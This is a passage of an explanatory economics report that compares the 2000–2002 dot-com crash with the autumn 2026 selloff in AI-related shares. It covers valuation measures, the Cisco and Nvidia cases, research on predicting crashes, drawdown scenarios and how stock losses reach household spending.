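# What the dot-com crash of 2000 can and cannot tell us about the damage from a fall in AI shares

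## The dot-com crash and the AI selloff of 2026 in outline

The dot-com crash was the fall in US internet, telecom and technology shares from March 2000 to October 2002. Investors had spent five years paying ever higher prices for companies that built or used the internet, and the crash came with a short recession in 2001. In the autumn of 2026, shares tied to artificial intelligence (AI) began to fall. These were the shares of chip makers, data center owners and firms that develop AI models. People wondering what a deeper fall would do to the wider economy turn to the dot-com crash because it is the most recent collapse centered on technology shares. An AI equity bust would be a large and lasting fall in AI shares. On 4 December 2026 it was still unclear whether the selloff was one.

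### What a share price is

A share is part-ownership of a company and entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays its owners for as long as it lasts. Buyers therefore pay today for money that will arrive later. The right price depends on how much money they expect to receive and how much they could earn by investing elsewhere, especially in safe government bonds. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) likewise describes interest rates and company profits as the two big levers on share prices.

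A textbook formula puts both levers in one line. Suppose a company will pay D dollars per share next year, the payout will grow at a yearly rate g forever, and investors want a yearly return r. The share is then worth

P = D / (r − g)

With a payout of $4, growth of 4 percent and a required return of 8 percent, a share's price is 4 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $100. If bond yields rise and investors now want 9 percent, the price drops to $80. It also drops to $80 if they still want 8 percent but expect growth of only 3 percent. Either change cuts the price by a fifth, even though this year's profits are the same. The price falls further when expected growth is higher. A share that pays $2 with growth of 6 percent is also worth $100, but the same rise in the required return takes it to $67. Internet shares in 2000 were of this kind, and so are many AI shares in 2026.

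A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. When the price falls from $100 to $80, the company loses no cash or equipment. Its owners are poorer on paper, but the fall harms the economy only when they, the company or its lenders act differently because of it.

Most market reports use an index, which is an average of many share prices. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies are concentrated, and the Nasdaq 100 covers roughly the 100 largest non-financial companies on that exchange. A drawdown is the fall of a price or index from its peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. By convention, a drawdown of 10 percent is a correction and one of 20 percent is a bear market, but neither threshold has an economic basis. The size of a drawdown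 also depends on whether it is measured at the closing price or at the day's low, which caused some confusion in November 2026.

"Bubble" is harder to define. Most people use it to mean a rise in prices beyond what future profits could justify, followed by a collapse. The economist Robert Shiller treats bubbles as a kind of social contagion, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, doubts that the concept is useful, because he thinks nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it ends.

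Economists disagree even about whether the Nasdaq was overpriced in 2000. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2006), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argued that uncertainty about future profits could have justified much higher prices than critics allowed. If growth for the earlier $4 share is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, instead of a certain 4, the formula gives a value of $67 in one case and $200 in the other. The average is $133, although expected growth has not changed. On this reading, prices fell after March 2000 because investors learned that they were in the low-growth case. The disagreement matters less than it may seem for estimating damage, because a household that has lost half its savings has lost them whether or not the old price was reasonable.

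### The dot-com crash, 1995 to 2002

Histories of the boom often begin in August 1995, when Netscape, an early web browser maker, sold shares to the public and their price doubled on the first day. The Nasdaq Composite began that year at about 750. On 10 March 2000 it closed at 5,048.62, nearly seven times as high, after gaining 86 percent in 1999. The economy was booming too. *Bubble Trouble?* (2025), S&P Global's comparison of the two episodes, puts average growth in real GDP (the country's total output, adjusted for inflation) at 4.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2000.

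Meanwhile the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from about 4.7 percent in early 1999 to 6.5 percent by May 2000, as Smith recounts in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (2025). This probably contributed to the crash, because higher rates hurt fast-growing shares most. But the crash did not come soon after rates began to rise. The Nasdaq Composite rose by almost 90 percent between the first increase, at the end of June 1999, and its peak.

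By 14 April 2000, five weeks after its peak, the Nasdaq Composite had lost 34 percent. It then gained a third between late May and 1 September, when the S&P 500 closed within half a percent of its record. Both indexes then fell through the autumn, although an observer on 1 September could reasonably have concluded that the trouble was over, or at least that it would stay inside the technology sector. The Nasdaq Composite ended the year 51 percent below its peak.

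The recession began in March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, and ended that November. The attacks of 11 September closed the stock exchanges until the 17th. The S&P 500 lost 11.6 percent in the week they reopened but recovered the loss by 11 October, so the attacks explain little of the overall decline. The accounting scandals did more lasting harm. The energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and the telecom company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Investors began to doubt companies' profit figures in general. The recession was already over when the S&P 500 lost another third of its value between the middle of March and 9 October 2002.

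| Index | Closing peak | Closing low | Drawdown | First close above the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,048.62 (10 March 2000) | 1,114.11 (9 October 2002) | 77.9% | April 2015, after 15 years |
| S&P 500 | 1,527.46 (24 March 2000) | 776.76 (9 October 2002) | 49.1% | May 2007, after 7 years |

The recoveries took so long partly because an index that falls 77.9 percent has to rise 353 percent to get back to where it was. The figures leave out dividends, which would shorten the wait, and inflation, which would lengthen it.

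US real GDP fell by only 0.3 percent from peak to trough in the dot-com crash, according to S&P Global, compared with 4 percent after the global financial crisis of 2008. Within five quarters it had risen above its old peak and stayed there. Three years after that peak it was 7 percent higher, compared with half a percent at the same point after the 2008 crisis. The rest of the world slowed too, and global growth fell from 4.3 percent in 2000 to 1.7 percent in 2001.

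The 0.3 percent fall in output somewhat understates the damage. If an economy that has been growing at 4.3 percent a year stops growing for a year, it ends up about 4 percent smaller than its trend implied, and people feel that shortfall in jobs and pay even if measured output hardly falls. But part of the late-1990s growth rested on spending that could not have continued, so measuring against the old trend overstates the loss. The true loss lies somewhere between 0.3 and 4 percent, probably well above 0.3 percent.

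Sources also differ on whether this was a recession. S&P Global writes that the United States just avoided a "technical" recession, meaning two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. That is correct in current statistics, which show GDP falling in the first and third quarters of 2001 but rising in the second.

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, sets the official recession dates using a different test. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It considers monthly figures on employment, industrial production, incomes and sales alongside GDP. Industrial production turned down in 2000, and employment peaked in March 2001 and then kept falling. In November 2001 the committee announced that a recession had begun in March, and in July 2003 it announced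 that the recession had ended in November 2001.

The two-quarter rule is also a problem because GDP figures are revised long after the event. A revision in July 2002 showed three quarters of falling GDP in a row, but later revisions turned the middle one positive again. Anyone applying the rule would have had to declare a recession and then withdraw it. The committee's dates are the better guide to damage, since lost jobs are a large part of what people mean by damage.

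### The AI selloff up to 4 December 2026

AI shares had already slid in June and July of 2026 and recovered. On 6 October the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite closed at records, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was approaching a market value of $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). But the rise had become uneven, with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty big companies, still about 5 percent below its August peak, as The Straits Times noted in *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

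Less than four weeks later the Nasdaq 100 was in a correction. MarketWatch, in *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), quoted Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, who said investors were questioning their assumption that all spending on AI was money well spent. By then a fund that tracks the index had fallen 10 percent from a record three times in one year. Phillips (2026), in *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018*, found that this had happened before only in those two years. The two episodes ended very differently, and two cases would be a poor basis for a forecast even if they had ended alike.

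The worst stretch so far was the week of 16 to 20 November. The S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 10.0 percent, measured from the previous Friday's closes in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). On the last day, Nvidia fell 14 percent after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining its accounting. That left the stock more than 40 percent below its October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

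Some commentators declared a bear market that evening. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen 20.2 percent below its record during trading but closed 19.84 percent below it (Lange, 2026, *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*).

On Monday, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had resigned earlier that month, and the company's shares rose 31.48 percent. The next day they fell almost 6 percent, and shares in Anthropic, a newly listed AI developer, fell below their $83 offering price, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026).

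Talk of a bear market returned on Wednesday 25 November, when the Nasdaq 100 dropped 4.7 percent during the day, to 20 percent below its record. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that the decline had erased more than $8.5 trillion of market value. Six chip-related companies accounted for over 60 percent of the fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23 percent.

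These are intraday figures. Buyers returned before the close, and the index finished only 0.6 percent down at 26,046.9, as the financial site 中财网 reported in *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅 纳斯达克100指数短暂进入熊市* (2026). That is 16.9 percent below the October peak of 31,361 given in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). On closing prices, the Nasdaq 100 therefore came within a fifth of a percentage point of a bear market on 20 November but was further from one on the 25th.

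The rebound continued into December. US shares had their strongest week in more than a year in the week to 27 November, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) gives the closing figures for that Friday, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) gives those for the following Tuesday.

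AI shares fell again on 4 December. Media reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target for the quarter. Nvidia, which was reportedly about to miss a deadline for filing its accounts, lost 7.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). An hour before the close, more shares in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to the Associated Press, so the selling was still concentrated in technology.

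| Close, 2026 | S&P 500 | Below 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | Below 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 25 November | 7,182.78 | 8.1% | 23,585.80 | 14.5% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 5.3% | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
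| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

The 2026 selloff is small by the standard of 2000. The Nasdaq Composite was down 18.1 percent at its lowest close, whereas in 2000 it lost 34 percent in five weeks and went on to lose 77.9 percent. The S&P 500 remained 6.6 percent above its level at the start of 2026, as can be calculated from the year-to-date figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Still, the late-November rebound is weak evidence that the worst is over, because the Nasdaq rose by a third in the summer of 2000 and then lost most of its value. Interest rates are another worrying similarity. On 4 December traders saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua, and the Federal Reserve also raised rates in 2000 after the market had peaked.

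### How a fall in shares reaches the economy

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78 percent in the dot-com crash, while US output fell 0.3 percent. Anyone using the crash as a guide has to explain this difference by tracing the steps through which falling share prices affected output.

When share prices fall, households that own shares become poorer and may spend less. Companies find it harder to raise money by selling new shares, and their investors lose patience with expensive projects, so the companies order fewer data centers and chips, or in 2001 fewer fiber-optic cables. The suppliers lose those orders, and some that borrowed because they expected growth go bankrupt. Their lenders take losses and may become more cautious even with sound borrowers. Employers cut jobs at each step, and people who have lost their wages spend less, which leads to another round of cuts. Lower interest rates and larger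 government deficits can reduce the damage at any point.

A fall in share prices takes time to damage the economy. The recession of 2001 began twelve months after the Nasdaq's peak, and on 4 December 2026 less than nine weeks had passed since the October record. The US unemployment rate of 4.0 percent reported that morning is good news about the economy before the selloff, but it came too early to show much of the selloff's effect.

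## How far share prices could fall

Estimates of economic damage start from an assumed fall in share prices, and a larger fall does more damage. A forecaster can choose the size of the fall by comparing today's prices with company profits, or by looking at how far prices fell in the past. Both methods give a wide range of possible falls.

### What investors paid for profits in 2000 and 2026

A price-earnings ratio (P/E) is a share price divided by yearly profit per share. If a share costs $100 and the company earns $5 per share, the ratio is 20. A high ratio means investors expect profits to grow, will accept a low return, or both.

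The answer depends on which profits one uses. The forward P/E uses the profits that analysts expect over the next twelve months. Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, uses average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Averaging keeps one unusual year from distorting the ratio, but it also means that CAPE reflects a lasting rise in profits only slowly.

| S&P 500 | March 2000 | 6 October 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
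|---|---|---|---|
| Forward P/E | about 25 | about 19 | about 17 |
| CAPE | about 43 | about 40 | about 37 |
| Ten largest companies' share of the index | about 25% | about 40% | about 40% |

The S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Prices had then risen 7 percent since January and expected profits 34 percent. Two weeks earlier, prices were up 13.3 percent and expected profits 31 percent, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). Those gains imply a ratio of about 19 near the peak. For December, dividing the index level of 7,297 by the $427.70 that analysts expect companies to earn in 2027 gives a ratio of 17.

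The CAPE figures for 2026 are rougher. They are based on the assumptions that the ratio was about 40 at the end of 2025 and that prices and ten-year average profits then grew at similar rates until October. The figures are consistent with published descriptions. In August, *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, described the US CAPE as close to its historical peak. In September, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, described it as approaching levels last seen at the dot-com peak.

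The S&P 500 looks almost as expensive as in 2000 on CAPE but quite ordinary on the forward ratio. The two measures differ because profits have grown very fast, to about $367 per index share in 2026, roughly double the ten-year average. The forward ratio is the better guide if these profits will last, but CAPE deserves more weight if they depend on a temporary spending boom.

24/7 Wall St. took the first view, writing that calling the market expensive relied on "stale math". But over the past 25 years, analysts' start-of-year earnings estimates have been 5.9 percent too high on average, according to FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). An error of that size would raise the December ratio only from 17 to 18, but a recession could raise it much more. In 2001 the operating profits of S&P 500 companies fell by about 31 percent. If profits fell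 that much from their 2026 level, share prices on 4 December would be 29 times earnings.

The dot-com crash was mostly a fall in what investors would pay for a dollar of expected profit. An equally deep fall from the 2026 peak would also need a large drop in expected profits. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the forward ratio fell from about 25 to about 14, which by itself took 44 percent off the S&P 500. Expected profits fell by only about a tenth. A return to 14 from 19 would take only 26 percent off the index. For the index to repeat its 49 percent drawdown, expected profits would have to fall by about 30 percent as well.

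The S&P 500 is clearly more concentrated than it was in 2000. Ten companies make up 40 percent of the index, so a 50 percent fall in their shares would take 20 percent off the index even if every other share held steady. In March 2000 the same fall would have taken off 12 or 13 percent. The selloff has changed the order of the largest companies more than their combined weight. By mid-November Apple, at $5.2 trillion, had overtaken Nvidia, at $4.0 trillion (Thoelcke, 2026, *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*).

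Profitability is the strongest argument against comparing AI shares with dot-com shares. About four in five of the companies that went public in 2000 were losing money, according to statistics kept by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales as net profit, while Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, kept 14 cents in its 2000 fiscal year. But AI profits are unevenly spread. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (December 2025) contrasted soaring profits at chip makers with quite limited income from AI software. The chip makers' profits come largely from their customers' capital spending, so they will last only as long as those customers can keep paying. Profits also do not prevent a fall in share prices, since Cisco's shares fell in the dot-com crash even though the company was solidly profitable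 in 2000.

### Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

Cisco's shares closed at a peak of $80.06 on 27 March 2000. The company earned 36 cents per share in the fiscal year that ended that July, so buyers paid 222 times earnings. To see what growth would have justified this, suppose that an investor wants a return of 8 percent a year and that after ten years the shares trade at an unremarkable 20 times earnings. Leaving out dividends, profits per share must then grow each year by

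g = [P × 1.08¹⁰ / (20 × E)]^(1/10) − 1

where P is the price paid and E is current yearly profit per share.

| | Cisco, 27 March 2000 | Nvidia, 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80.06 | $243.37 |
| Yearly profit per share | $0.36 | $7.91 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 222 | 31 |
| Share price needed after ten years | $173 | $525 |
| Profit per share needed by then | $8.64 | $26.27 |
| Growth needed | 37% a year | 13% a year |
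| Total yearly profit needed | about $64 billion | about $640 billion |

Cisco's earnings grew 14 percent a year for a decade, reaching $1.33 per share in fiscal 2010, a very good record for a large company. At 20 times earnings the shares were worth about $27, and in the spring of 2010 they traded at about $26. A buyer at the peak had still lost two-thirds of the money, because 14 percent growth was far below the 37 percent needed. Cisco's preferred profit measure, which left out some acquisition costs, was 53 cents per share for 2000. Using that figure lowers the growth needed to 32 percent, still far more than Cisco achieved.

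The shares fell 89 percent to their low in October 2002, as telecom customers stopped ordering. They did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025, when yearly profit per share was about seven times its 2000 level. Thoelcke puts the gain from 3 January 2000 to November 2026 at 195.4 percent, including dividends. The shares had already risen 48 percent between that January day and the peak, so someone who bought at the peak only doubled their money in more than 26 years. That is a return of about 2.6 percent a year, barely more than inflation.

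Nvidia's share price reached a record $243.37 during trading on 6 October 2026, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026). The earnings per share of $7.91 cover the four quarters reported by then. That figure is the $4.90 earned in the 2026 fiscal year, minus $1.84 for the first half of that year, plus $4.85 for the first half of the next, as NVIDIA (2026) reported in August. These earnings include gains on stakes in other companies, which added $23.7 billion before tax in the latest half-year. Without those gains, the price was about 34 times earnings, and the growth needed rises to 14 percent a year.

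Growing as fast as Cisco did in its disappointing decade would have been just enough to justify Nvidia's peak price. By this test, Nvidia in October 2026 was far less overpriced than Cisco in March 2000, if it was overpriced at all. Analysts expected Nvidia's profits to grow so fast that its shares cost only about 17 times the profits forecast for the next year.

But the same growth rate is harder for a larger company to reach. Cisco started from yearly profits of $2.7 billion, and Nvidia from $193 billion. To earn $640 billion a year at its current profit margin, Nvidia would need yearly sales of more than $1.1 trillion, about two and a half times the annual pace of its latest quarter. Its customers would have to earn enough from AI to pay for those purchases. If they could not, and Nvidia's profit per share fell by half, the shares would be worth $79 at 20 times that profit, two-thirds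 below their peak.

Cisco's history also shows that a technology can succeed while its early shareholders lose. The internet grew enormously after 2000, and Cisco sold much of the equipment that carried it. Buyers at the peak lost because they paid more than any company's likely success could justify. Others lost because they owned the wrong company or sold too early. Amazon's shares fell 94 percent from their 1999 peak to their 2001 low before becoming one of the best investments of the era. EconoFact finds the same pattern in railroads, where overbuilding led to mass bankruptcies even though the lines went on to transform the economy. Evidence that AI is useful, even very useful, is therefore little help in predicting whether AI shares will fall.

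### Research on predicting crashes

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices in December 1996, when CAPE was about 28, well above its long-run average. The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day he spoke and then doubled. Even at the bottom of the dot-com crash, almost six years later, it stood at 777. The high valuation was a correct sign of trouble, but it didn't help predict when prices would fall.

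In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You responded to Eugene Fama's doubts by testing more systematically whether anyone can spot a bubble in advance. They found 40 cases in US industries from 1926 to 2014 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of these cases the shares crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40 percent or more within the next two years. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the boom. It was about 20 percent after a gain of 50 percent relative to the market, 53 percent after a gain of 100 percent, and 80 percent after a gain of 150 percent.

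Yet an investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have gained little. Returns after a doubling were not unusually low on average, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Even in the industries that crashed, prices first rose by another 30 percent on average. This evidence supports Fama's view of average returns but not his view of crashes. Booms with more volatile prices, more new share sales and faster-accelerating prices were more likely to end in a crash. Several of the 40 cases belong to the same boom of the late 1990s, so the sample contains fewer than 40 independent cases. The results also concern single industries, and a 40 percent crash in one industry need not bring down the whole market.

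*DotCom Mania* (Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, 2003) tries to explain why internet shares began to fall when they did. It covers about 400 internet companies, whose shares returned more than 1,000 percent in the two years to February 2000. By then these companies made up 6 percent of the US market's value and 20 percent of its trading. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Internet shares were hard and expensive to borrow, so most pessimists didn't short them and optimists set the price.

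Part of the scarcity came from lock-ups, agreements that stop founders, employees and early investors from selling their shares for a period after a company goes public, usually about six months. So many companies had listed in 1999 that an unusually large number of lock-ups ended in the first half of 2000. Insiders sold, and prices fell. The selling could have contributed to the fall, but so could rising interest rates. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz (2006) found in *Options and the Bubble* that pessimists could have bet against internet shares quite cheaply by trading options. This weakens the claim that short-selling costs kept prices up, but insider selling could still have triggered the fall.

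The explanation fits Nvidia and Microsoft poorly because their shares are plentiful and easy to borrow. It fits newly listed AI companies better. If Anthropic's insiders accepted a lock-up of the usual length, a large supply of its shares will reach the market in spring 2027.

Pástor and Veronesi (2006) argued that uncertainty about growth could explain the Nasdaq's peak without assuming that investors were irrational. The uncertainty required was large, but they considered it plausible because it also explained why the shares were so volatile. Critics can reply that nobody observes this uncertainty directly, so modellers who are free to choose its level can justify almost any price.

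In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi explained why share prices might fall even when a new technology works. At first only a few small companies use it, so its failure would barely affect the economy, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. Once the whole economy adopts it, a failure would hurt everything at once, and investors demand a higher return for bearing that risk. The $100 share in the earlier example pays $2, with expected growth of 6 percent and a required return of 8 percent. If adoption raises expected growth to 6.5 percent but the required return to 9.5 percent, the price drops to $67 even though the outlook for profits has improved. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns of this kind in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares.

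Andersson and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that a correction is likely whether or not there is a bubble. If prices are rational, they expect a correction once AI becomes a risk to the whole economy. If overconfident investors have pushed prices too high, they expect a correction when the confidence fades, and probably a sharper one. They also stress that nobody can predict the timing, and that valuations could be much higher in the future even after a correction.

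The post's conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it gives no probability, size or date, and because in the rational version profits can grow fast enough to outweigh the higher return that investors require. Its historical cases (railways, electricity, radio and the internet) are famous partly because they ended in crashes. Greenwood and his coauthors also count the booms that did not crash, and their results suggest that the odds of a crash are nearer to even for an industry whose shares have doubled.

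### Rallies during the dot-com crash

Share prices fell five separate times during the dot-com crash, with a large rally after each of the first four, although the crash looks like one long slide on a chart of the whole period.

| Nasdaq Composite, closing prices | Fall | Rally that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March to 23 May 2000 | 37% | 35%, to 17 July 2000 |
| 17 July 2000 to 2 January 2001 | 46% | 25%, to 24 January 2001 |
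| 24 January to 4 April 2001 | 43% | 41%, to 22 May 2001 |
| 22 May to 21 September 2001 | 38% | 45%, to 4 January 2002 |
| 4 January to 9 October 2002 | 46% | – |

The rallies lasted between three weeks and three and a half months. Each gained more than 20 percent, which by the usual convention made it a new bull market, but each time the index later fell to a lower low. The Nasdaq Composite gained about 10 percent from 20 November to 1 December 2026, less than in any of those rallies.

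The broad market was also slow to fall. The S&P 500 did not close 20 percent below its peak until 12 March 2001, almost a year after the peak. Two months into the dot-com crash, it was down about 10 percent. On 4 December 2026, at a similar stage of the fall in AI shares, it was down 6.7 percent. This similarity does not prove that a larger fall will follow, because real recoveries also start with rallies, as they did in the spring of 2020 and the spring of 2025.

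### Matching share falls across the two episodes

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column published on 22 November, compares how far the shares of seven technology companies fell in 2000 and in 2026. All seven companies were prominent in the dot-com era and still exist. Mackintosh measured each company's fall from its 2000 high to the end of that year, and from its 2026 high to the time of writing.

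| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52 percent for 2000 and 51 percent for 2026. Mackintosh concluded that nobody could tell from these figures alone which of the two was the burst bubble. He found a similar split in the wider market. In 2000, utilities and makers of household staples rose by more than 40 percent while technology shares fell, and in 2026 health care shares rose 24 percent from late April. The S&P 500 fell almost 15 percent from its high to the end of 2000 and was 12 percent below its high when he wrote.

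This is good evidence that some AI-related shares had already been severely damaged in November, even though the S&P 500 had fallen only modestly. It is much weaker evidence about the future. The average falls in 2000 and 2026 match, but different companies fell most in each year. All seven companies survived the dot-com crash, so the list leaves out the many whose shares became worthless. Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips for games in 2000 and had little in common with the company of 2026.

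After similar falls, shares can also move in opposite directions. Cisco lost another 78 percent between the end of 2000 and October 2002, while Nvidia's shares roughly quadrupled in 2001 before collapsing. A share that has halved may be cheap or still very expensive. At the end of 2000, Cisco cost more than 100 times its yearly profit. On 20 November 2026, Nvidia cost about 14 times its profit over four quarters, including the $2.70 per share it had reported three days earlier. Cisco's investors were still paying for years of growth, while Nvidia's were pricing in a real chance that its profits would shrink or, with a regulator reportedly examining its accounts, prove overstated.

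Mackintosh himself noted the most important difference, which is that the dot-com crash led to a recession that then dragged down shares unrelated to technology. By late November 2026 no recession had followed.

### A reference scenario

Nobody can predict the size of a crash, so it makes sense to calculate the damage for three sizes. The reference scenario is a fall of 35 percent in the S&P 500 from its close of 6 October 2026, lasting at least a year. The milder and harsher cases are falls of 25 and 50 percent. Mitra and Rapach use the same three sizes in their study of consumer spending, and past drawdowns also support the choice.

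They count five drawdowns of more than 25 percent since the middle of the twentieth century. Daily closing prices since 1950 show nine, including brief ones such as the pandemic crash of 2020. The nine falls were 25, 27, 28, 34, 34, 36, 48, 49 and 57 percent. The median is 34 percent, so 35 percent is a typical severe fall. The milder case matches the smallest of the nine, and the harsher one is almost the same as the fall between 2000 and 2002.

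| Fall from 6 October | S&P 500 level | Further fall from 4 December | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,864 | 20% | 2027 profits 10% below forecast, P/E of 15 |
| 35% | 5,082 | 30% | 2027 profits 20% below forecast, P/E of 15 |
| 50% | 3,909 | 46% | 2027 profits 30% below forecast, P/E of 13 |

The last column helps check whether the numbers are reasonable. Analysts expect profits to grow by about 17 percent in 2027. In the reference scenario, profits would shrink by 7 percent, and investors would pay slightly more for each dollar of profit than they did at the low of October 2002. Neither assumption is extreme. The 50 percent case would require profits to fall by 18 percent and investors to be more pessimistic than in 2002, so it is less likely without a recession.

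For the whole index to fall 35 percent, the selling would also have to spread well beyond AI. If the ten largest companies make up 40 percent of the S&P 500 and everything else holds its value, those ten would have to lose 87 percent. It is more plausible that the ten would lose 60 percent and the rest 18 percent. The rise in health care shares shows that the selling had not spread this way by November 2026.

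The reference scenario requires the fall to last a year, and this matters as much as the fall's size. The S&P 500 lost 34 percent in early 2020 and was back at a record within six months. It also lost 34 percent in 1987, and no recession followed. Households and companies have little reason to change their plans for a loss that soon reverses. Falls of at least 35 percent have happened about once every two decades since 1950, so the reference scenario is unlikely in any given year. The odds are probably higher after a boom like that of the 2020s, but the research gives no reliable way to estimate how much higher.

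## From share prices to household spending

Household consumption accounts for nearly 70 percent of US output, so even a small cut in it can do more damage than the collapse of a whole industry. When share prices fall, households spend less because they are less wealthy. The size of this wealth effect depends on how much stock they own and how many cents of yearly spending they cut for each dollar they lose. The Federal Reserve measures household stock wealth fairly well. Most of the disagreement about the damage comes from the second number, known as the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of stock wealth, which estimates put anywhere from less than 1 cent to 5 cents or more.

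### Who owns shares and how a loss reaches spending

US households owned $74.0 trillion of shares on 30 June 2026, counting those in funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). That was 38 percent of their net worth and more than the $49.8 trillion their homes were worth. At the end of 2022 they had owned $38.6 trillion of shares. Their holdings grew by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.

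In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, about 58 percent of families had some stock, and the median holding among them was about $52,000. But wealthy households own about 87 percent of all shares, according to an RBC Economics figure cited in the newsletter Briefs.

A fall in share prices can reduce household spending, even though few people sell shares to buy groceries. Retirees who live partly off their shares have less to draw on. Workers whose retirement accounts have shrunk may save more of their pay, and rich shareholders who borrow against their portfolios can borrow less. Falling share prices can also make some households worry about their jobs and put off buying a car, even if they own no shares.

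As a rough illustration, someone who spends only the return on their shares, 3 percent a year after inflation, must eventually spend about 3 cents a year less for each dollar the shares lose. People usually delay the cut because they wait to see whether the loss will last and may check a retirement account only a few times a year.

Rich households can absorb a loss more easily. A family whose $10 million portfolio shrinks by a third can keep spending much as before, while one with $50,000 in shares may have no other savings and find it expensive to borrow. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) estimated the difference from national quarterly data going back to 1989. An extra dollar of wealth of any kind went with 0.8 cents of extra yearly spending among the fifth of households with the highest incomes, and 7.5 cents among everyone else.

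By these estimates, households outside the top fifth would account for 70 percent of the spending lost when share prices fall, though they own only about a fifth of household shares. For each dollar that the stock market loses, they would cut spending by about 1.5 cents and the top fifth by about 0.65 cents, according to figures that the consulting firm RSM drew from the study.

A group that does much of the spending may still cut little of it when its shares fall. Most commentary assumes otherwise. Fortune (2025), for example, linked the danger of a market fall to research by Moody's, which found that the top tenth of earners did half of all spending. How much high earners spend is also uncertain. RSM lists estimates for the top fifth that run from 36 percent of spending in a government survey to 59 percent from Moody's.

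But the 7.5 cents is probably too high for shares. Poorer households hold more of their wealth in homes, so the figure may mostly reflect house prices. When Beach and colleagues split wealth by type of asset instead, they found about 5 cents per dollar for real estate and only slightly more than 1 cent for shares.

### What a comparison of US counties found

Share prices drop when investors expect a recession, so spending may fall after the stock market does without the market having caused it. More national data would not solve this problem. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, addressed it by comparing counties.

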